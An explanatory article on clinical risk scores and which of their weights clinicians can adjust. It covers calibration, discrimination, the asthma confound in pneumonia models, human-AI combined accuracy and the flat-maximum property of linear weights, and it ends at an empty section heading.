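# Letting Clinicians Set the Weights in a Medical AI Score

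## What is a clinical score, and which parts of it can a user change?

A clinical score is a number calculated from facts about a patient, such as age, blood results and existing illnesses. It estimates how likely a disease or event is, or ranks the treatments a doctor might choose. Some scores fit on a card and need only addition, while others require machine-learning software. With most scores, the clinician enters the facts and reads the result. A smaller group of tools also lets the clinician change how much each fact counts or how much each predicted outcome matters in the calculation.

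In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026) tested an adjustable prototype that ranks five antidepressants with 22 physicians. For each drug, the screen shows a predicted chance of remission (the depression lifting) and predicted risks of weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue. Sliders set how much each of these four outcomes counts. The researchers wrote the probabilities themselves, using the pharmacological literature and expert opinion, to stand in for a real model's output. One of their invented patients, Jack, is an older man with mild to moderate depression, high blood pressure and diabetes who worries about gaining weight.

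Suppose Jack's doctor looks only at remission and weight gain. A simplified version of the tool's arithmetic multiplies the risk of weight gain by the weight set on the slider, then subtracts the result from the chance of remission. This is a weighted sum, which multiplies each item by its weight and adds the results. The drugs then score as follows.

| Drug | Chance of remission | Risk of weight gain | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 2 | Score at weight 4 |
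|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escitalopram | 81% | 5% | 81 | 71 | 61 |
| Venlafaxine | 79% | 8% | 79 | 63 | 47 |
| Sertraline | 76% | 6% | 76 | 64 | 52 |
| Mirtazapine | 75% | 20% | 75 | 35 | −5 |
| Bupropion | 69% | 1% | 69 | 67 | 65 |

Bupropion ranks last with the slider at zero, second at two, and first at four. Escitalopram offers 12 more percentage points of remission and bupropion 4 fewer points of weight gain, so the two tie when weight gain counts three times as much as remission. Moving the slider does not change any of the predictions in the second and third columns.

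### From a patient's details to a probability

The sliders act on probabilities that must come from elsewhere, and most clinical scores only supply such probabilities. There are many of these scores. Khalifa, Magrabi and Gallego (2019), in *Developing a framework for evidence-based grading and assessment of predictive tools*, reviewed the 426 tools then listed on MDCalc, a reference website for doctors, and counted 107 that concerned the care of individual patients and made a prediction.

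CHADS2 is a very simple score for the risk of stroke. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) reproduces a table in which a total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 1.9%, a total of 2 to 4.0%, and the maximum of 6 to 18.2%. The five items are the score's variables, and the points are its predictive weights, the numbers that determine how much a variable raises or lowers an estimated risk.

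A panel of experts chose the points in CHADS2. The usual alternative is to estimate the weights from the records of past patients, and the standard method is logistic regression, which has this form:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the predicted probability, each x is the value of a variable, and each b is that variable's coefficient, or predictive weight. The intercept b₀ sets the starting level for someone whose variables are all zero. The sum s can be any number, and the formula converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a risk of 50%, and a sum of −2.2 gives 10%. Because the conversion is not linear, the same coefficient adds different amounts of risk for different patients. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which raises one patient's risk from 10% to about 18% and another's from 50% to about 67%.

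Coefficients with decimals are awkward on a ward round, so designers often turn them into whole points. Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, did this for the 4C Mortality Score, which predicts death in hospital. They fitted a logistic regression to 35,463 patients in England, Scotland and Wales, shrinking the coefficients to guard against fitting noise. They then scaled the coefficients to points that give a total between 0 and 21. Age can add the most points, with none for patients under 50, two for those in their fifties, four for those in their sixties, six for those in their seventies and seven for those aged 80 or over.

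Suppose Jack, who is 74, enters hospital with covid-19. He gets six points for his age, one for being male and one for his diabetes. His high blood pressure adds no points because the researchers did not collect data on it. His breathing rate of 24 breaths a minute adds one point, and his oxygen saturation of 90% adds two. He is fully alert, so he gets no points for consciousness. A moderately raised urea level adds one point, and a high level of C reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, adds two. His total is 14. When the researchers checked the score on later patients, 31.4% of those with 9 to 14 points died, compared with 61.5% of those with 15 or more.

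To act on a predicted risk, someone has to add a decision threshold, the risk above which the clinician acts. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains the choice with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for choosing advanced over conservative surgery. Using it means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. In general, a threshold t implies that the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a correct alarm equals t/(1 − t), which at 10% is one ninth. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds for ADNEX from 5% to 40%, which means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one at 5% and up to three for every two at 40%.

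### Ranking well and getting the percentages right

A score can be good or bad in two separate ways. The first, discrimination, is how well it ranks people who will have the outcome above people who will not. For example, a score might predict a risk of death of 40% and 15% for two patients who die, and 20%, 10% and 5% for three who survive. Pairing each patient who dies with each survivor makes six pairs, and in five of them the patient who dies has the higher predicted risk, so discrimination is 5/6, or 0.83. Statisticians call this figure the c statistic or the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

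Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a score gives 100 people a 10% risk each, about 10 of them should have the outcome. If 25 do, the score understates the risk for that group, even if it ranks patients well.

A model can have good discrimination and still be badly calibrated. Dividing all five risks in the example by 100 keeps them in the same order, so discrimination is still 0.83. But the patient whose predicted risk was 40% now has a predicted risk of 0.4%, and a doctor with a 10% threshold would do nothing. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about ADNEX. After such a division, its AUROC would not change, but its predictions would steer even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer away from advanced surgery.

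Real scores show a milder mismatch between how well they rank patients and how accurate their percentages are. In 894 women, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, yet 23% more of them had cancer than the model predicted. The 4C score had an AUROC of only 0.77 in a new group of 22,361 patients, but predicted and observed deaths were both 30.1%. Changing a score can damage its ranking, its percentages or both, so checking only one may miss damage to the other.

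### Five places where a user can intervene

Between the patient's details and the final decision there are five points at which a tool can hand over control.

1. The choice of variables. Profitlich and Sonntag (2019), in *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models*, built a web page for kidney specialists at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The doctor picks an event to predict, for instance rejection of a transplanted kidney within a week, and ticks the variables that might matter, such as age at transplant or blood group. An algorithm then sets the points, giving most variables zero and usually keeping about five to seven.
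2. The predictive weights. Here the user changes the points or coefficients directly, for example by cutting the six points that 4C gives a patient in his seventies. How far the risk then moves depends on the patient as well as on the change.
3. The outcome weights. These are numbers that say how much a predicted benefit or harm matters to the people deciding, and Jack's doctor changes one by moving the weight-gain slider.
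4. The decision threshold. Ustun and Rudin count it as an advantage of risk scores that users can pick the threshold after the score is in service, since the score supplies a risk at every level and not just a yes or no. The Berlin web page includes a chart of how a model performs at different thresholds, to which the doctor can add more.
5. The final result. The clinician reads the score and overrules it, perhaps because of something that no variable captured.

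Changing the variables or the predictive weights is input control, because the user acts before the model calculates. Overruling the answer is output control. Changing the outcome weights or thresholds falls between the two, because these apply after the risk model has run but before the ranking or recommendation appears. A tool may offer any combination of these five controls, so a vendor who calls a score "adjustable" tells a buyer little without specifying which parts users can change.

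### A fact about risk, or a priority

Predictive weights and outcome weights are judged by different standards, even though both are numbers that feed a sum and could be set with a slider. Jack's two scores illustrate the difference.

How strongly age predicts death from covid-19 is an empirical question. Suppose Jack's doctor thinks six points is too many for a man of 74 and cuts it to two. The altered score will predict a lower risk for patients in their seventies, and a hospital can compare that prediction with how many of them die. If more die than predicted, the doctor was wrong, regardless of his experience or how strongly he feels about it.

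How much weight gain matters relative to remission is a different kind of question. Data can show that escitalopram carries a 5% risk of weight gain and bupropion 1%, but not whether one case of weight gain should count a third, half, or a tenth as much as a remission. Kleinerman and colleagues similarly note that AI can predict the risk of an outcome but cannot by itself determine the outcome's subjective value. Evidence can still inform the choice. Jack has diabetes, and he might well push the slider further if he learned how extra weight might affect it. But two patients who know the same facts can set the slider differently without either being mistaken.

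Whether a number is a predictive weight depends on what it represents, not on who chose it. A panel of experts chose the points in CHADS2, but they are still predictive weights that can be corrected using stroke records. The designers of the 4C score decided in advance to count every comorbidity equally, so diabetes and dementia each add one point. They did this for simplicity, but they could still test how it affected prediction. A machine-learning model that took the major comorbidities separately ranked patients only slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.77.

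The decision threshold is one of the priorities. Choosing 10% for ovarian surgery means deciding how many unnecessary operations are acceptable to treat one cancer, and Van Calster and colleagues note that this number may vary with the patient, the health system and even the clinician. They object to picking the threshold that maximises a purely statistical measure such as the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), because this treats the rates of missed cases and false alarms as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

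Problems arise when someone uses one kind of weight for the other's purpose. A doctor who feels that older patients deserve extra caution might give age more points. The score would then overstate their risk and mislead everyone who reads it as a probability, including the patient. Lowering the threshold for acting on these patients' scores would provide the same caution without distorting the percentage.

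### Set once by designers, or each time at the bedside

Any of these choices can be made once, when a team designs the tool, or again for every patient. The 4C points are the same in all hospitals, and so are the age bands, which the team used so that doctors could calculate the score without an app or a calculator. Jack's slider resets for each new patient. The Berlin web page falls in between, because the doctors who use it act as designers and build a scoring table that can then serve many patients.

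A single tool can mix the two. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes PETRUSHKA, which also ranks antidepressants. It combines efficacy (how severe the symptoms are after eight weeks), acceptability (whether the patient stops taking the drug for any reason) and side effects. In the first version, the designers gave each of the three a weight of 0.333. During the consultation, the clinician can exclude drugs that would not suit the patient's history or other medicines. The patient enters on a separate device which side effects are most important to avoid, and the algorithm divides the side-effect weight among them accordingly. The tool then shows three drugs, and the patient and clinician choose one together.

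The patient therefore has real control, but only within limits someone else set. Even a patient who cared only about weight gain could give it at most the whole side-effect share, which equals the weight of efficacy. This design doesn't allow the three-to-one ratio that tied bupropion with escitalopram for Jack. Whether the limit is a sensible safeguard or an imposition is debatable, but patients couldn't tell from the on-screen questions that it exists.

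### Why a feature-importance display is not a control

Many medical AI tools show a patient's risk alongside the variables that contributed most to it. A common method for identifying these variables is SHAP, which divides the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction among the variables. On a chart of these contributions, a bar might show that age added ten percentage points to a patient's predicted risk. Users can easily mistake such a bar for an adjustable weight.

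The mistake does little harm with a simple points table, where the contribution and the weight are nearly the same. Jack's age adds six points to his total, and six is the number in the table. A complex model has no such entry. It may combine age with oxygen level and urea in hundreds of branching rules. SHAP calculates its bar for age afterwards as a summary, so editing the bar would not change the rules.

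The bar also doesn't reliably show what would happen if the patient's details were different. The unsigned blog essay *AI explainability in clinical settings needs work* describes a model that University of Washington researchers trained to predict mortality without using body mass index. SHAP still attributed part of the prediction to body mass index, because it tends to rise and fall with variables that the model did use. The essay also cites work from the University of Toronto against the assumption that a variable with a SHAP value near zero can change without affecting the prediction. These reports are second-hand, but they support only the modest caution that a bar of ten points for age does not mean the same patient would have a risk ten points lower if younger.

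The antidepressant prototype shows a stacked bar beside each drug, which splits its total into the parts due to remission, weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue. The bars change whenever the doctor moves a slider on the same screen, but the doctor cannot adjust them directly.

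## When does a clinician's judgement add to a machine's calculation?

Giving clinicians control over a score makes sense only if they know something that the calculation leaves out. Since 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, researchers have argued about how often clinicians have such knowledge. Meehl collected about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as parole violations or recovery from psychosis. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

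### The case for the formula

Grove and Meehl (1996) later defined the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Both methods start from data about a person, such as test results and life history. In the clinical method, someone thinks the data over informally, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a judgement. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, turns the data into a prediction. A doctor who adds up the 4C points by hand is therefore using the mechanical method.

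*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than clinicians' predictions. Mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experience did not close the gap, and clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview with the patient, although one might have expected interviews to favour them.

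A formula's main advantage over a clinician is consistency. It gives a patient's age the same weight every time, while a doctor's weighting varies between Monday morning and the end of a night shift. Suppose a doctor rates the same patients twice, some weeks apart, and his two sets of ratings correlate at 0.64. If the variation is random, the correlation between his ratings and the true outcomes is √0.64, or 0.8, of what it would be if he weighed the facts the same way every time. A correlation of 0.50 would fall to 0.40, even if his medical knowledge were sound.

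In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, which copied the clinician's usual weights without the day-to-day variation. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Even formulas that give every item the same weight often predict well, so the exact weights may matter less than applying them consistently.

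These comparisons don't test a large part of clinical work, because they begin after someone has gathered the facts, and in a hospital that is usually a clinician. The 4C score can't produce a total for Jack until a nurse has counted his breaths and a doctor has judged whether he is fully alert.

### Facts the formula never receives

Meehl himself described a case in which anyone should abandon the formula. An equation uses a professor's age, academic field and personality to calculate a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. This rules out the trip, but the equation has no variable for broken legs because its designers left out such rare events.

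Jack's doctor could learn a fact like the broken leg. With the weight-gain slider at four, bupropion came first in Jack's ranking of antidepressants. If he now mentions that he had a seizure last year, his doctor should cross bupropion off the list, since the drug makes seizures more likely.

Clinicians say that they often hold such facts. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 qualitative studies of clinicians working with AI tools that analyse tables of patient data. Clinicians frequently complained that the tools had no access to free-text notes, bedside observations or conversations with the patient. One intensive-care clinician, after trying a system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, expected to gather "one or two pieces of reliable, better-quality data" at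 the bedside. Interviews like these show that clinicians believe they have extra information, but not whether that information improves their predictions.

A clinician's judgement may not improve on the calculation, because people see exceptions where there are none. Suppose a score makes the right yes-or-no call for 80 of 100 patients, and 4 of its 20 errors involve a fact it never received. A doctor who reverses only those 4 calls raises the total to 84. Another doctor reverses those 4 and, on a hunch, 20 more, of which the score had 16 right. He corrects 4 more errors but introduces 16 new ones, which leaves 72 correct calls, fewer than the score made alone.

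The professor's broken leg is convincing because anyone can verify it and its effect on his evening is nearly certain. Other people can't verify a clinician's feeling that a patient will probably do well, and the feeling is a much less certain guide to what will happen.

### The model that learned that asthma protects

A clinician may also know that the data are misleading. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a large American project of the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The aim was for doctors to admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose many internal weights have no readable meaning. On one dataset a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

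Another method in the project produced if-then rules from the same data. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Caruana recalls in a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the team showed this rule to the project's doctors. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real, because patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In later lecture slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

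Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 asthmatic patients would die if treated at home, and that intensive care reduces this to 6. About 11% of the 14,199 patients whom Caruana and colleagues later analysed died. Because the asthmatic patients' death rate would be lower than this, any model that fits the records well would give asthma a negative weight. A hospital that used the model to decide admissions would then send home patients whose low death rate depended on being in hospital.

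The negative weight correctly reflects how often asthmatic patients die under the care they usually get. The admitting doctor needs to know how often they would die without that care, but the records include almost no asthmatic patients who went without it. The usual checks also miss the error if the test patients come from the same hospitals. Those patients have had the same treatment, so the model can still rank them well by risk and accurately predict their chances of dying. Correcting the asthma weight might even make the model's results on them look worse. Data can show that a predictive weight is wrong only if they bear on the decision at hand.

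The team chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients. They knew several ways to repair a network's handling of asthma, such as removing the variable or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar errors that nobody had spotted. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive care, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but the team could see the negative coefficient and change it to zero or a positive number.

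That choice made the predictions less accurate. The philosopher Alex John London has called a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice", since worse predictions can also lead to deaths. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) replies that accuracy alone doesn't make patients healthier, because the benefit depends on how doctors and patients respond to a prediction. The pneumonia case offers a more direct reply, because the dangerous weight helped raise the model's measured accuracy. London's warning still matters, though, since a drop in AUROC from 0.86 to 0.77 means ranking many patients worse, including those without asthma.

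With newer methods, choosing a readable model sacrifices less accuracy. Caruana and colleagues fitted a model that adds up one curve for each variable, plus a few terms for pairs of variables, so that a person can inspect and edit every part. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression and the 0.846 of random forests, which are less readable. It too had learned that asthma lowers the risk, and it had learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that early or aggressive treatment explained those two results as well.

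The doctors could say that the asthma weight had the wrong sign, but not what the right number was. Setting it to zero would imply that asthma made no difference, which they also believed to be false.

### How accurate are clinicians and AI together?

Meehl compared clinicians with formulas. But most medical AI tools show their answer to a clinician, who then decides, so the practical question is how well the two perform together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. It reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is expressed in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

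| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the more accurate of the two would have done better alone. One set of experiments produced results in both directions. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine, whereas people who are worse than the machine tend to overrule it at the wrong times. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

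The pooled experiments include students and online workers as well as doctors, and some of the tasks are not medical. The relevant baseline also depends on what a hospital is allowed to do. The first row of the table, where the combination clearly outperforms the baseline, is most relevant to a hospital that cannot legally let a machine decide alone.

The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases. When participants received explanations but no feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of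 the two alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the contrast. Such feedback is also hard to provide in medicine. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home with a wrong diagnosis may not learn of the error for weeks, if at all.

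If the doctor and the AI each give an answer independently and a fixed rule combines them, nobody has to decide when to trust the machine. Berger and colleagues regard the benefits of this approach as well documented. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems. People and AI made different errors, which partly cancelled out. A doctor who is less accurate than the machine can therefore still improve the combined diagnosis, provided the two make mistakes on different patients.

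Recent AI systems diagnose some written cases much more accurately than individual doctors do. In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

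The test is more demanding than a multiple-choice exam. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which introduced an earlier version, explains that the doctor or AI must choose which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals findings on request. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 physicians in that version had no textbooks or colleagues to consult. The 2026 study let physicians use references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives their score without references as 22%, so access to references narrowed the 61-point gap with the AI by 14 points. The study still did not include the specialist teams that would normally take on cases this hard.

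Every fact in this test comes through the case file, so a doctor cannot notice anything at the bedside that the machine could not also request. The headline figures also compare doctors and AI working separately. If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found holds for these systems, a generalist who consulted MAI-DxO and kept the final say would score well above 36% on such cases but below 83%, though the benchmark did not test this. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

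Better diagnosis helps patients only if it also changes their treatment. Parsons and colleagues cite two systematic reviews of randomised trials, which found that AI decision support often had a modest effect on patients' outcomes.

### Impression, override or changed weight

A tool can let clinicians' judgement into a calculation in several ways, and each suits a different kind of knowledge. The Wells score for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, makes the doctor's impression one of its inputs. Six of its seven items are findings:

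- signs of a clot in the leg (3 points)
- a heart rate above 100 (1.5)
- recent surgery or immobility (1.5)
- an earlier clot (1.5)
- coughing up blood (1)
- cancer (1)

The seventh item gives 3 points if the doctor thinks an embolism is the most likely diagnosis. In the common two-level version, a total above 4 leads to a CT scan, while at 4 or below a blood test may be enough to rule out an embolism.

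A patient with a heart rate of 110 soon after an operation scores 3 points. If the doctor thinks an embolism is the most likely explanation, the total rises to 6 and the patient goes for a scan. But the doctor's judgement is worth only 3 points, so it can't put a patient over the threshold for a scan by itself.

The HEART score, for chest pain in the emergency department, works similarly. It gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The doctor scores the history by how suspicious the patient's story sounds. A 55-year-old man with high blood pressure and normal test results gets 2 points from the other four items. His total is 2 if his story sounds harmless and 4 if it sounds highly suspicious, which puts him above the low-risk band of 0 to 3.

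This arrangement suits knowledge that a doctor has about nearly every patient but can't easily break down into separate facts. Because doctors record their impression each time, researchers can measure how well it predicts and adjust its points to match. Two doctors may hear the same story differently, so using the impression brings back some of the inconsistency that formulas remove, but the fixed points limit how much this can change the score. The impression may also overlap with the other items. A doctor who suspects an embolism because of a fast pulse partly counts the pulse twice, and weights estimated from patient data can allow for that overlap only on average.

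An override suits a broken-leg case, in which a rare fact about one patient is decisive. Jack's seizure would make a poor slider setting, because it has nothing to do with how much he minds gaining weight. It would also make a poor variable in the model if hardly any patients in the data had had a seizure. His doctor only needs to remove bupropion from the list, as the clinician can in PETRUSHKA, and record the reason. If many doctors record the same reason, the designers have found a variable missing from their model.

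It makes sense to change a predictive weight when clinicians know something about a whole group of patients, or about why the records look as they do. The doctors who explained the asthma rule knew something that applied to every asthmatic patient, so the right response was to correct the model once for all of them. Changing weights patient by patient loses the formula's main advantage. A doctor who raises the weight of oxygen saturation for Jack and lowers it for the next patient is using the clinical method again, even though a formula still computes the score.

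Outcome weights express priorities rather than predictions, so the evidence that formulas predict more accurately than clinicians does not apply to them.

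## How much does a score change when its weights change?

The doctors in the pneumonia project could say that asthma should raise a patient's risk, but not by how much. Doctors who want to adjust a predictive weight often won't know the right size either. Psychologists in the 1970s found that the exact size of a weight has little effect on how patients are ranked. It has a much larger effect on the predicted risk percentage shown on the screen.

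### Random weights against expert judgement

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights come from a method, such as regression, that fits the outcomes as closely as possible. It is "improper" if the weights are set some other way, such as choosing them by intuition, making them all equal or drawing them at random.

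Dawes and Corrigan had tried random weights in 1974 on five data sets for which human judges had also made predictions. They first standardised each variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a test score between 500 and 800 would affect the prediction far more than a grade average between 3 and 4. They then decided whether each variable should raise or lower the prediction, and drew only the size of its weight at random. They drew 10,000 sets of weights for each data set. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, with averages for the judges and the random models.

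| Outcome to predict | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
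| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges every time, and equal weights did better than both. Equal weights also predicted new cases better than regression in three of the four comparisons, because regression partly fits chance patterns in its training sample.

The exception, which is the only clinical example, had 861 patients and 11 variables, or 78 patients per variable. The grades data had 90 students and 10 variables, or 9 students per variable. Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 cases per variable before expecting regression weights to predict new cases better than equal weights do. The 4C team had far more than that, so the table gives them little reason to prefer equal weights.

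Dawes's best-known example has only two variables. The rule subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex, and predicts a happy marriage if the result is positive. Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples did the reverse, so the rule was right for 40 of 42. The rule needed no estimated weights, but it did depend on someone knowing which two things to count and which one to subtract.

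### The flat maximum

A score's weights can usually move fairly far from their best values, in any direction, with little loss of accuracy. Statisticians call this the flat maximum, because a graph of accuracy against the weights is nearly flat around its peak. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) describes it as a common finding.

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of k standardised variables, and each pair has correlation r. One version of the score uses the weights w₁ to wₖ, and the other gives every variable a weight of 1. Let W be the sum of w₁ to wₖ and Q the sum of their squares.

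Each variable has a variance of 1 and a covariance of r with every other variable. Its covariance with the equal-weight total is therefore 1 + (k − 1)r. Multiplying by each variable's weight and adding gives the covariance between the two scores:

covariance = W(1 + (k − 1)r)

The two variances follow in the same way. The second contains W² − Q because this term is the sum of all the products of two different weights.

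variance of the equal-weight score = k(1 + (k − 1)r)

variance of the weighted score = Q + r(W² − Q)

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

correlation = W√(1 + (k − 1)r) / √(k(Q + r(W² − Q)))

For the weights 3, 2 and 1, the number of weights (k) is 3, their sum (W) is 6 and the sum of their squares (Q) is 14. If the variables are uncorrelated, the correlation between the weighted score and an equally weighted one is 6/√42, or 0.926. If each pair of variables correlates at 0.3, it rises to 0.965. So a score that counts the first variable three times as much as the third puts patients in nearly the same order as one that counts them equally.

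Changing the weights has a similarly small effect on accuracy. Suppose 3, 2 and 1 are the best possible weights, and the score correlates at 0.50 with the outcome. Equal weights would lower that correlation to 0.46 (0.50 × 0.926) with uncorrelated variables, and to 0.48 with the correlated variables. A doctor who moves one slider usually changes the score much less than this. Raising the first weight from 3 to 4 gives a score that correlates at 0.99 with the original, even if the variables are uncorrelated.

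Two doctors' scores can differ more from each other than either does from the standard score. If one doctor uses the weights 3, 2, 1 and the other uses 1, 2, 3, each score correlates at 0.93 with the standard equal-weight score, but the two correlate at only 0.71 with each other.

### Conditions and corrections

In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) tried to prove that equal weights are nearly always good enough. The theorem concerns k uncorrelated, standardised variables whose correct coefficients are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. Wainer calculated that if a forecaster uses 0.5 for all of them, the expected loss is less than k/96 of the variance in the outcome. Wainer concluded that prediction alone very rarely calls for unequal weights.

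The figure was half the correct value. The loss on each variable is the squared gap between its correct coefficient and 0.5. Wainer added up these squares across the range but did not divide by the range's width, which is 0.5. The average is 1/48 per variable, so the expected loss with three variables is about 6% of the variance, not 3%. Laughlin published a correction of the theorem in 1978. *Een empirisch onderzoek naar de bruikbaarheid van vereenvoudigde gewichten in multipele regressieanalyses* (Pijl and Nijsse, 1977) also gives k/48 for k variables. Pijl and Nijsse predicted which type of secondary school Dutch pupils would reach, using two or three variables at a time. Equal weights usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but in two of their analyses the loss was more than 6%.

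Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, found a worse problem with Wainer's theorem. When variables are uncorrelated, each one explains a share of the variance equal to its squared coefficient. With coefficients spread as Wainer assumed, the average share is about 27%, so four variables would have to explain more than 100% of the variance, which is impossible. The theorem can therefore hold for at most three variables, which would together explain about 81% of the variance. Few medical scores could explain that much. Laughlin (1979), in *A Bayesian Alternative to Least Squares and Equal Weighting Coefficients in Regression*, notes that Wainer had since tempered the claim.

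The flat maximum doesn't depend on Wainer's theorem, but it does require every variable to be counted in the right direction. A fast breathing rate is a bad sign and a high oxygen saturation is a good one, so adding them without reversing one would cancel out useful information. In the 3, 2, 1 example, reversing the sign of the middle weight lowers the correlation with the original score to 0.43. The pneumonia doctors' knowledge that asthma should count as a danger was therefore more useful than a precise weight would have been.

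A score can also change substantially when one variable has most of the weight. Weights of 10, 1 and 1 give a score that correlates at only 0.69 with the equal-weight version. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* shows that adding a second variable with equal weight can predict worse than the first alone. Suppose one test correlates at 0.6 with the outcome and another, unrelated to the first, at 0.1. Their equal-weight sum correlates at 0.49, which is lower than the first test's 0.6.

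In *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, Newman (1977) compared equal weights with regression on simulated data, where the correct coefficients are known. Equal weights did better only when the coefficients were all positive and not far apart, and the sample had fewer than about 50 cases. Newman concluded that equal weights are rarely appropriate in practice. This seems to conflict with Wainer's enthusiasm for them, but the two were partly answering different questions, because equal weights can do worse than regression in almost every comparison and still be only slightly worse in each.

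### One patient who moves a long way

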